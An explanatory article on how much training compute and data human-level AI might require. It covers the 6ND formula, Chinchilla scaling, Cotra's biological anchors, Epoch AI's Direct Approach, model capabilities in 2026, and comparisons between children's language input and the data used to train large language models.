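# How much computing power and data human-level AI needs, and who could build it

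## What are compute and data requirements, and how are they counted?

Current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. To set the parameters during training, a program feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from text to predict what comes next. It processes the text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word.

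A compute requirement is the amount of arithmetic needed to train a system to some level of ability, and a data requirement is the number of examples needed. How large these requirements are for human-level ability, and how quickly they fall, largely determines whether only a handful of companies with very large data centers could build such a system, or whether volunteers who pool their machines, or even one person with a gaming computer, could too. Some laws apply only above a given amount of training arithmetic.

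### Operations, and operations per second

Computing is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measures a total and FLOP/s measures a rate, like miles and miles per hour. Because the totals are so large, they are usually written in shorthand, with 6e22 meaning 6 × 10²². Older papers sometimes use another unit for the total. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports training in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs in 24 hours, or 8.64e19 FLOP.

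A FLOP/s figure is only meaningful at a stated precision, because chips can hold each number in 32, 16 or 8 binary digits (bits), and they usually process shorter numbers faster but less exactly. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute whose estimates supply most of the public figures on AI computing, studied 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run both video games and AI training) released between 2006 and 2021. It found that the number of 32-bit FLOP/s a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years.

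### Where C = 6ND comes from

For language models one short formula gives the training compute:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Kaplan and colleagues got the 6 by adding the operations in the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, the network multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. The backward pass then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error. At every layer it does two calculations, each about the same size as the forward one. The first gives the correction to that layer's parameters, and the second carries the error back to the previous layer. Together they add 4N, for a total of 6N operations per token.

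The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens of text, using machines that communicated over the internet. The formula gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6e22 FLOP for this training run. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the same total.

The formula 6ND is approximate. For Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, it gives 5.0e23 FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives 5.76e23 from a fuller count. One thing 6ND omits is the computation needed to compare each token with the text before it. Kaplan and colleagues worked with passages of 1,024 tokens, where that computation is small. By their formulas, it equals the whole 2N term once the passage is 12 times as long as the network is wide, which is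 about 98,000 tokens for a network 8,192 numbers wide. 6ND therefore underestimates the compute needed to train on very long passages.

In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only part of the network, so N should count only the parameters active for each token, not the total, which is often much larger. D counts all tokens processed, including repeats. A developer who trains on the same 100 billion tokens ten times needs enough computing to process a trillion tokens, but has to find only 100 billion tokens of text.

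### Running a model, memory and bandwidth

Running a finished model (inference) needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token, or 2e10 for the 10-billion-parameter model. Since training takes 6N per token, a model must process three times as many tokens in use as it did in training before inference has used as much compute as training. A popular model can pass that point, and then the size of the network affects total compute more than the length of its training does.

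A machine is also limited by the size and speed of its memory, which FLOP do not measure. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the parameters of the same model take up 20 gigabytes. Training needs several times more memory, because the machine also stores a correction and some running averages for every parameter. To write each token, the chip has to read every parameter from memory, but it does only two operations with each. For a 1,000-token answer, a card that computes at 8.3e13 FLOP/s and reads a terabyte per second, roughly what a top gaming card manages, spends a quarter of a second on arithmetic and about 20 seconds on reading. Large services reduce the reading per answer by serving many users at once, so that each parameter is read once for all of them. Even so, output does not simply grow in proportion to FLOP/s. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that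 the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Bandwidth between machines is a separate limit. At 60 megabits per second, which Epoch AI uses as a typical home upload speed, sending one 16-bit copy of the 10-billion-parameter model takes about 45 minutes. Machines that train a model together have to exchange updates of about that size repeatedly.

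### How to split a budget between parameters and tokens

Because C depends on the product of N and D, a developer can spend the same budget on a large network that reads little or a small one that reads a lot. Compute-optimal training is the split that gives the lowest error. Researchers look for it with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to many training runs and then use to predict a model's error. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted

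$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where L is the average error in predicting the next token, E is the part no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable, and the other two terms are the penalties for too few parameters and too little data. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α) at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works this through: with α near 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A, the ratio is the well-known 20 tokens per parameter. By that standard a 10-billion-parameter model calls for about 205 billion tokens and 1.23e22 FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger network. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one fixed training schedule for all runs, which made short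 runs look worse than they were. They then tested their own advice with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, more than four times its training text and the same compute. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

The 20-to-1 ratio only minimizes training error for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. INTELLECT-1 was trained on 100 tokens per parameter. Developers who expect heavy use often deliberately overtrain a small model like this, because a smaller model needs less compute for each token once it is in use. The best ratio also depends on the training text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which higher-quality data lowered it.

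Sample efficiency is how much a learner achieves from a given amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger networks reached the same error with fewer tokens, so a developer who is short of text can make up for some of it with a larger network and more computing per token. In the fitted formula, this has a limit, because increasing the network size N does not reduce the data penalty B/D^β.

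### One gaming card beside a data center

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, has a peak rate of about 8.3e13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, so it could do at most 2.6e21 FLOP in a year (about 3.15e7 seconds). Real training falls well short of the peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI assumes that large data centers achieve 30% of peak, and at that rate the card would do 7.9e20 FLOP in a year. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 2.6 billion parameters on about 51 billion tokens. (Working in 16 bits can raise the card's rate by a factor of two or more, which does not change much in what follows.) A year is a generous allowance, since Epoch AI sees economic reasons to avoid runs longer than about nine months.

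Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1e25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The card would take about 8,000 years to do that much computation at its theoretical peak. OpenAI's run lasted 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft data center in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs in a month.

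As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which Epoch AI puts at about 5e26 FLOP. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the run used 246 million hours of work by H100s (a data-center GPU from Nvidia) and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. It warned that these estimates rely on public statements from xAI that are often vague.

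Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives a newer, higher figure second-hand, from an October 2026 *New York Times* article that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion calculations (just under 1e27). If that is right, the largest run has roughly doubled in compute since Grok 4 and is close to the level that the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters about in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), with a deadline of June 2027.

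The second-to-last column below shows each total divided by the amount of computation one RTX 4090 does in a year at 30% of its peak speed. This does not account for memory, and most of these models would not fit on a single card.

| Training run or machine | Compute (FLOP) | Time on one RTX 4090 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 1.8e19 | 8 days | Parekh, relaying the *New York Times* |
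| RTX 4090 for a year, at 30% of peak | 7.9e20 | 1 year | arithmetic |
| RTX 4090 for a year, at peak | 2.6e21 | 3.3 years | arithmetic |
| Compute-optimal model, 10 billion parameters | 1.23e22 | 16 years | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6e22 | 76 years | Epoch AI |
| Gopher, Chinchilla | 5.8e23 | 730 years | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 27,000 years | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8e25 | 48,000 years | Epoch AI |
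| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 | 81,000 years | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 640,000 years | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | just under 1e27 | about 1.3 million years | Parekh, relaying the *New York Times* |

The compute figures for the big commercial models are less certain than they look. If a developer publishes N and D, anyone can estimate compute as 6ND. If not, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run, as it did for GPT-4. Failing that, it infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI labels an estimate in its database "confident" if it expects the figure to be within a factor of 3 of the true value, while "speculative" estimates may be off by a factor of 30.

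"Training compute" also normally means the final run alone, without the experiments and failed attempts before it. Epoch AI estimates that final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are counted. The first developer to build a given system therefore needs far more compute than the table shows, while a later developer who already knows the method may need little beyond the final run.

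A later developer can also build on computing that somebody else paid for. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model's 6ND leaves out the computing that went into the larger one. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so the owner of a gaming card can use a model that the card could never have trained.

### Three meanings of "human-level"

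People use "human-level" for at least three different things, and the compute and data questions change with each.

One meaning of "human-level" is matching people on tests. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, Hoffmann and colleagues list the average human rater at 34.5% and human experts at 89.8%. GPT-3, trained with about 3e23 FLOP by the 6ND rule, scored 43.9%. One could say that a language model reached human level on this test in 2020, if the standard is the average rater, or that Chinchilla was still far from it in 2022, if the standard is experts. The compute question is how much training a given score requires, and past models provide a fair amount of evidence on it. The data question is mostly whether enough text exists on the test's subjects.

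Doing a whole job is much harder. A bookkeeper's year consists of thousands of linked steps, many of which nobody writes down, and an early mistake spoils later work. The compute requirement now includes inference, since a system that does the job only by generating enormous amounts of text may cost more than the bookkeeper. The scarce data are records of long tasks with their outcomes. Developers can produce some of these by letting a model attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and training on the scores (reinforcement learning). This eases the data shortage but requires more compute. In INTELLECT-2, a Prime Intellect model trained this way, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as the machines that trained it, according to Epoch AI.

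The remaining meaning of "human-level" is learning a new skill as quickly as a person does. This depends on sample efficiency, and a high test score is weak evidence of that. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to get its MMLU result, far more than anyone reads in a lifetime. Estimates of the human brain's computing are most relevant here, because a person gets from birth to adult competence using the computing of one brain. A system that learned as efficiently as a person might fail every exam at first, but it would not need trillions of tokens.

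## How much computing would it take to train a human-level system?

If a brain runs at about 1e15 FLOP/s, a common central estimate, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, then growing up uses

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{9}\ \text{s} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This figure is the lifetime anchor, one of six ways that Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used facts about biology to estimate training compute. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, had asked her when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the algorithms of 2020. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is a higher bar than passing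 exams and probably higher than doing one person's job.

### Why Cotra raised the lifetime figure

Cotra doubted that 1e24 FLOP would be enough. Even if a human lifetime was the right comparison, her median estimate was 1e27 FLOP, a thousand times higher, though she admitted that this factor was somewhat arbitrary. She gave three reasons for raising the estimate. First, AI systems were already getting far more experience than any person does. By her count, GPT-3 had read for about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, had played for 10,000. Second, babies may start life with useful knowledge from evolution. Third, she cited a comparison in which human technologies typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts.

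David Schneider-Joseph, a reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, objects to this use of technology comparisons. Dialysis machines are much less efficient than kidneys, but that was also true twenty years earlier, so the comparison provides almost no information about the learning algorithms of 2020. That seems right, although it doesn't address Cotra's point about the amount of experience.

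Cotra then ruled out all values below 1e23 FLOP. AlphaStar had used about that much, at a cost of about $1 million, and if that were enough to produce a transformative system, some company would presumably have built one. She also discounted values between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, with smaller discounts for higher values. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 1e28 FLOP.

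### Training a network the size of a brain

Cotra put most of her weight on a different calculation. She supposed that a transformative model would be a neural network about as powerful as a brain, and asked how much training a network of that size would need:

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

F is the number of FLOP the model does per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much information as a person does in one second. P is its number of parameters, and KP^α is the number of training examples that a network of that size needs. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. H is about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be years for running a company, because decisions take so long to show results.

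Cotra's central value for F was 1e16, ten times her estimate for the brain. Networks of the usual design would do very roughly 30 FLOP per parameter each second at human speed, which gives about 3e14 parameters. She took K as 1,700 and α as 0.8. With a horizon of one year, or 3.2e7 seconds, the result is

$$10^{16} \times 3.2\times10^{7} \times 1700 \times (3\times10^{14})^{0.8} \approx 2\times10^{38}\ \text{FLOP}$$

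Cotra's own median for long horizons, calculated from full probability distributions instead of single values, is about 1e38. With horizons between a second and 17 minutes, it falls to about 1e31. The choice of horizon therefore changes the median by a factor of ten million, and she called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

She considered long horizons plausible because developers might have to train a network to develop its own, more efficient way of learning (meta-learning). A transformative system would probably have to pick up unfamiliar work about as efficiently as a person, and standard training methods had not come close to that in decades of use. To find out whether one version of the network learns better than another, developers would have to let both try to learn a skill, and each trial would last as long as the learning takes.

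Her small-scale example was a model that learns a new video game as fast as a person. With 3 billion parameters, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour, the formula gives about 2e25 FLOP. That would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had done it.

Cotra also saw ways around long horizons. A human supervisor can reward a step that is likely to pay off later, much as parents praise children for doing homework. Developers can break a long decision into short pieces of reasoning and train the model on the pieces. Some skills might also carry over from short tasks to long ones without extra training.

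### The genome and all of evolution

Evolution took much longer than a lifetime to produce the brain. To estimate its computing, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 1e16 seconds, by the computing done in all animal brains at any moment. Most of that happens in tiny animals. Roughly 1e21 nematode worms at 10,000 FLOP/s each add up to 1e25 FLOP/s, slightly more than all seven billion humans at 1e15 each. The evolution anchor is therefore

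$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP/s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Cotra thought engineers could improve on evolution fairly easily, for instance by using smaller populations and less noisy measures of success. She still kept the median at 1e41, partly because she had left out any computation that took place before true neurons evolved and so might have undercounted.

The genome anchor is a compromise between these approaches. Evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so Cotra assumed a model with 7.5e8 parameters that runs at brain-like speed and trains with horizons of one to 32 years. Her median estimate was about 3e33 FLOP. She was skeptical of this anchor because a mouse genome is about as large as a human one. By the same reasoning, a mouse-scale system that quickly learns video games should have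 cost only a couple of million dollars to train, but various attempts to build such systems had failed.

Epoch AI summarized the report in 2022 and listed the weight Cotra gave each anchor. Some medians in the summary differ from Cotra's by about a factor of ten. The last column below shows each median divided by 5e26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

| Anchor | Median, with 2020 algorithms | Weight | Multiple of Grok 4 |
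|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 FLOP | 5% | 20 |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 1e31 FLOP | 15% | 20,000 |
| Genome | 3e33 FLOP | 10% | 6 million |
| Neural network, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 FLOP | 30% | 60 million |
| Neural network, 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 FLOP | 20% | 200 billion |
| Evolution | 1e41 FLOP | 10% | 200 trillion |
| More than any of these | | 10% | |

To estimate dates, Cotra projected how quickly algorithms would improve, chips would get cheaper and budgets would grow. The model gave an 8% chance that a transformative system would be affordable before 2030 and a 47% chance before 2050, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

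The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, so any one of them is hard to treat as a measurement. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms of the method that he had heard, but still found it useful for setting limits on AI timelines.

### Estimates from language models

By 2022 language models were good enough that forecasters could start from them instead. Boaz's June 2022 post *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* estimated that existing models would have to grow to very roughly 10 to 100 trillion parameters to work as above-average employees in many remote jobs. Because a larger model also needs proportionally more text, the training cost rises with the square of its size, to between $50 billion and $5 trillion at 2022 prices. At 20 tokens per parameter, training would take 1.2e28 to 1.2e30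 FLOP. Boaz expected scale alone would not be enough, since a model that is right 95% of the time can still go badly wrong over a conversation of twenty steps.

Epoch AI published a more formal method, the Direct Approach, in 2023. In this method, a judge reads a text and tries to tell whether a model or a human expert wrote it. The judge has to read more before deciding when the model is better. If the judge could not tell even after reading a whole scientific paper, the model could presumably do work like a scientist's, which Epoch AI considered a strong candidate for a transformative ability.

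The scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues links the amount of reading to training compute. What matters here is the excess error, L − E, which is the part that more parameters or data could remove. It is also the average amount of evidence that each token of human text gives an ideal judge that a human, and not the model, wrote it. To reach odds of r to 1, an ideal judge needs ln(r)/(L − E) tokens. People are worse judges, so the number is multiplied by a slowdown factor s:

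$$k \approx \frac{s\,\ln r}{L-E}$$

Epoch AI polled its own staff for estimates of k and s. The 80% confidence range for k was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and the median for s was 53. For the scaling law, Epoch AI used A = 306 and α = 0.34 in the parameter penalty, and B = 411 and β = 0.28 in the data penalty.

Suppose k is 21,000 tokens, the middle of the range, and the judge wants odds of ten to one. An ideal judge would need about 400 tokens, so the excess error has to fall to about 0.006. Under the formula, this takes a minimum of about 9e33 FLOP, with a model of 8e14 parameters trained on 1.8e18 tokens. Epoch AI considered such results soft upper bounds, because there may be ways to automate good reasoning that take less compute than imitating people this closely. It therefore multiplied the number of orders of magnitude between 1e25 FLOP and each result by five sevenths, which lowers the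 example to about 2e31 FLOP.

The result depends heavily on k. With these constants, doubling the length of text multiplies the compute by about 90, and Epoch AI's 80% range for k gives compute estimates that span thirteen orders of magnitude before the final adjustment. The formula also comes from models trained on internet text at a tiny fraction of this scale. Scientific papers report experiments, so a model might match the writing without being able to do the research.

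Combined with projections of spending, chips and algorithms, the Direct Approach gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI and a 57% chance that it would arrive by 2030. Epoch AI stressed that these figures came from a model that extends current trends and were not its overall judgment.

### How the forecasts have turned out

The largest training runs had passed the original lifetime anchor by 2022, when Google trained PaLM with about 2.5e24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the anchor, and training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 1,000 times the anchor, if the reported figure is right.

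Cotra's adjusted medians assume 2020 algorithms, but newer algorithms get more out of each FLOP. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) uses an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, Grok 4's compute was worth about 1.2e29 FLOP in 2020 terms and GPT-6 Astra's about 7e29. Both are well past Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, 1e28, and neither model has had an effect close to that of the Industrial Revolution. Her next anchor, 1e31, is more than ten times higher than either figure.

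Cotra's dates were wrong largely because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She expected gains of about 30% a year, based mostly on one study of image recognition, and warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. According to Astral Codex Ten, she expected effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to nearly 700-fold. When John Crox put the newer numbers into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, its date moved from 2043 to 2030.

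In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. She had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to set off the larger changes, and that it would take a smaller model and shorter horizons than automating science in general.

The blogger Nostalgebraist was right to complain that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, and to mention, almost in passing, algorithmic progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had argued that researchers would find a new approach before brute force paid off, making the anchors irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten finds no such new approach as of early 2026, though it credits him with expecting AI sooner than Cotra did.

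The 2022 estimate for remote workers has not been tested, because no publicly known training run has reached 1.2e28 FLOP. At Grok 4's estimated cost per FLOP, a run of that size would cost about $12 billion, a quarter of the original cost estimate.

Some forecasters have since stopped basing their estimates of the computing requirement on the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It bases this estimate on the length of the coding tasks that models can complete, as measured by the evaluation organization METR.

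### What systems of late 2026 can do

The best models now do extremely well on difficult tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, claims 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, reported 99.9% only with a setup that includes features OpenAI designed. With the standard setup it uses to compare models, it reported 62.7%.

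Models are less reliable at practical computer work. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary software, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, meaning that it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

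Doing a whole job remains harder than scoring well on a benchmark. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its index of general capability. Epoch is one research institute applying its own standard to its own tasks, so the result may not carry over to a call center or a law firm. But it suggests that a model can score very high on benchmarks and still produce work that an employer would not accept.

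### Why the largest runs use more than a lifetime of computing

One explanation for the 500-fold overshoot is that today's training methods are very inefficient. A brain learns with 1e24 FLOP, so a learning algorithm as good as the brain's could in principle do the same. Today's models seem inefficient mostly because they need so much data, not because their networks are too large. Chinchilla used only about half of the lifetime anchor's compute, yet a person reading at the speed Cotra assumes would need more than 400 lifetimes to read its training text. If this explanation is correct, the compute needed for human-level ability could fall greatly, perhaps suddenly, once someone finds a method that learns from much less data. Cotra saw no plausible way to find such a method quickly, which is one reason she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%.

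Others would say that 1e24 is too low because it leaves out the evolutionary search that produced a brain capable of learning so fast. On this view, the largest training runs are still far too small. Models should remain poor at whatever evolution spent a long time selecting for, especially learning unfamiliar skills quickly, until training grows by many more orders of magnitude or developers find a shortcut. Slow learning in current models fits this explanation and the inefficiency explanation equally well. A new algorithm that used little compute and learned from as few examples as humans do would be strong evidence against the idea that developers must repeat much of evolution's search.

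Progress on long tasks counts somewhat against the anchors that require the most computing. Language models train largely by predicting the next token, which has a very short horizon, but they now complete tasks that take people many hours. Cotra had listed this kind of carry-over as one way horizons could turn out shorter. Her horizon is how soon training can show whether a change helped, not how long a task the finished model can do. Astral Codex Ten confuses the two when it concludes that the shortest horizons are now ruled out because models can do tasks lasting seconds and are still not generally human-level. Also, no known run has reached Cotra's short-horizon median of 1e31 in 2020 terms.

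It is also possible that the lifetime anchor was roughly right, and that human-level AI has already arrived in the sense of matching people on tests. An error of a few hundred times is small for an estimate of this kind, when the alternatives run up to 1e41 FLOP. If so, moderately larger runs and more training on long tasks should close the rest of the gap. This account will look doubtful if models trained with 1e28 or 1e29 FLOP, and with better algorithms than today's, still fall short of Epoch AI's employee standard. Another weakness is that it relies on a meaning of "human-level" chosen after the results were known. Cotra's lifetime anchor estimated the computing needed for a system that would transform the economy, and a model that passes exams but cannot yet hold a job at a research institute does not meet that description.

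## How much more data do language models need than people?

Chinchilla's training text would take a nonstop reader 400 lifetimes to read. The gap between people and current language models is larger than that, because people take in far less language than a nonstop reader would, and developers now train models on at least ten times as much text as Chinchilla had.

### Counting the words

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that children hear about a million words a month in talkative surroundings and about 100,000 in homes with little talk. By age 10, that comes to between 12 million and 120 million words. Later recordings fit these estimates. In *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), eight American families ran cameras and microphones for 12 to 14 hours a day, for up to 990 days. The speech near each infant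 came to between 6 and 27 million words.

Reading adds to the total. Frank's upper estimate for a 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week is 400 million words. In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel assumes 2,000 words per waking hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood.

Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1-405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, according to the 6ND rule. Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models on 36 trillion. Many leading developers no longer publish how many tokens they train on, and Patel estimates tens to hundreds of trillions. The table converts words to tokens at three quarters of a word per token.

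| Person | Words | Tokens | Llama 3.1 had more by a factor of | 100 trillion tokens is more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child of 10, little talk at home | 12 million | 16 million | 980,000 | 6 million |
| Child of 10, much talk at home | 120 million | 160 million | 98,000 | 630,000 |
| Adult, at 2,000 words an hour | 200 million | 270 million | 58,000 | 370,000 |
| Keen reader of 20 | 400 million | 530 million | 29,000 | 190,000 |

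Most of these ratios are around 1e5 to 1e6, but older comparisons give smaller ones. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap at three or four orders of magnitude, which fits a training set of up to a trillion words. *Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025) says a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years, which also works out to about a trillion words.

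The ratio has grown because developers collected more text, not because models became worse at learning. It measures how much data models are trained on, which may be far more than they need, since text has been cheap and many developers deliberately overtrain their models.

### Sight, sound and touch

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that counting words misses most of what a child learns from. He took two million optic nerve fibers, each carrying 10 bytes a second, and the 16,000 hours (5.8e7 seconds) that a child is awake in its first four years:

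$$2\times10^{6} \times 10\ \text{bytes/s} \times 5.8\times10^{7}\ \text{s} \approx 1.2\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, is 20 trillion bytes. By this count, a four-year-old has received nearly 60 times as much data as a model trained on that set.

LeCun's rate per fiber is probably too high. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea pig retinas, that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second, an eighth of his figure. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene. If the second eye adds a fifth to the first eye's total, the four-year-old has received about 86 terabytes, not much more than the 72 terabytes of text used to train Qwen 3. Much of that visual data is repetition, since a kitchen wall looks the same from one second to the next. Patel estimates that all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood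 amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would mean the largest models receive roughly a thousand times as much data. Depending on the method of counting, people receive far more data than language models, about as much, or far less.

Blind people are better evidence than any of these conversions. Someone blind from birth gets almost none of the bytes in LeCun's calculation, yet grows up to talk and reason as well as sighted people do. So the volume of visual data can't be what makes people fast learners. Patel makes the same argument from deaf people who rely on reading and sign language, but it is weaker because sign languages are full languages and a deaf child of signing parents gets plenty of language. A learner may still need some contact with the world, which blind children get through touch, hearing and movement.

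Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* describes an experiment in which Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a model on some of what one child saw and heard. A boy named Sam wore a head camera on and off between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The team paired still frames from 61 hours of footage, roughly 1% of Sam's waking time over those months, with transcripts of the speech he heard. Given a word and four pictures, the model chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It also recognized many of the objects in pictures from other sources.

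The model learned only a small part of what Sam did. It picked up tens of words, all nouns for physical objects, while a two-year-old understands about 300. It did well on "sand" and "car" but scored at or below chance on "hand" and "room", and children don't learn words in that order.

Raviv and colleagues had far more material, 1,900 to 6,600 hours of audio per child, though they used only the speech, not the video. Their model started with random parameters and was trained on the speech from one child's days in order, with some earlier speech replayed at the end of each day. It learned thousands of words at close to that child's pace. This is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the team had software read the transcripts aloud in a clean voice, which removed the noise and echo of a real home. Also, a word counted as learned once the model could reliably predict its sequence of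 sounds, which doesn't require knowing what the word means.

Meta, Stanford and other institutions built a larger test, the EgoBabyVLM Challenge, around some 1,000 hours of video from cameras worn by babies and toddlers. Leading models that handle both images and text did much worse on this messy footage than on tidier collections, according to DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, a Turkish news report.

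None of these recordings lets a model choose what to look at. Caroline Rowland, of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, thinks this is a large part of the difference, because children crawl toward what interests them, point at it and put it in their mouths. A model trained on Sam's footage gets the results of Sam's choices, which depended on what Sam already understood, and can't turn the camera toward something the model itself hasn't yet learned.

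### What 100 million words can teach

The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, tests how well language models can learn from about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants train on at most 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in Strict-Small. Under rules introduced in 2025, the total number of words a model processes, counting repeats, can be at most ten times its track's limit. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), only 28 million of the 100 million words in the standard collection are speech directed at children, and much of the rest comes from children's books, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles.

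*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists what the organizers now score. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the model is given pairs of nearly identical sentences (for example "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps") and passes if it assigns the correct one a higher probability. Other tests cover everyday knowledge, keeping track of what is in which box, and, after some further training, answering questions about a passage. The organizers also score how closely the model resembles people, based on whether readers slow down at words to which the model assigns a low probability and whether the model learns words in about the same order as children.

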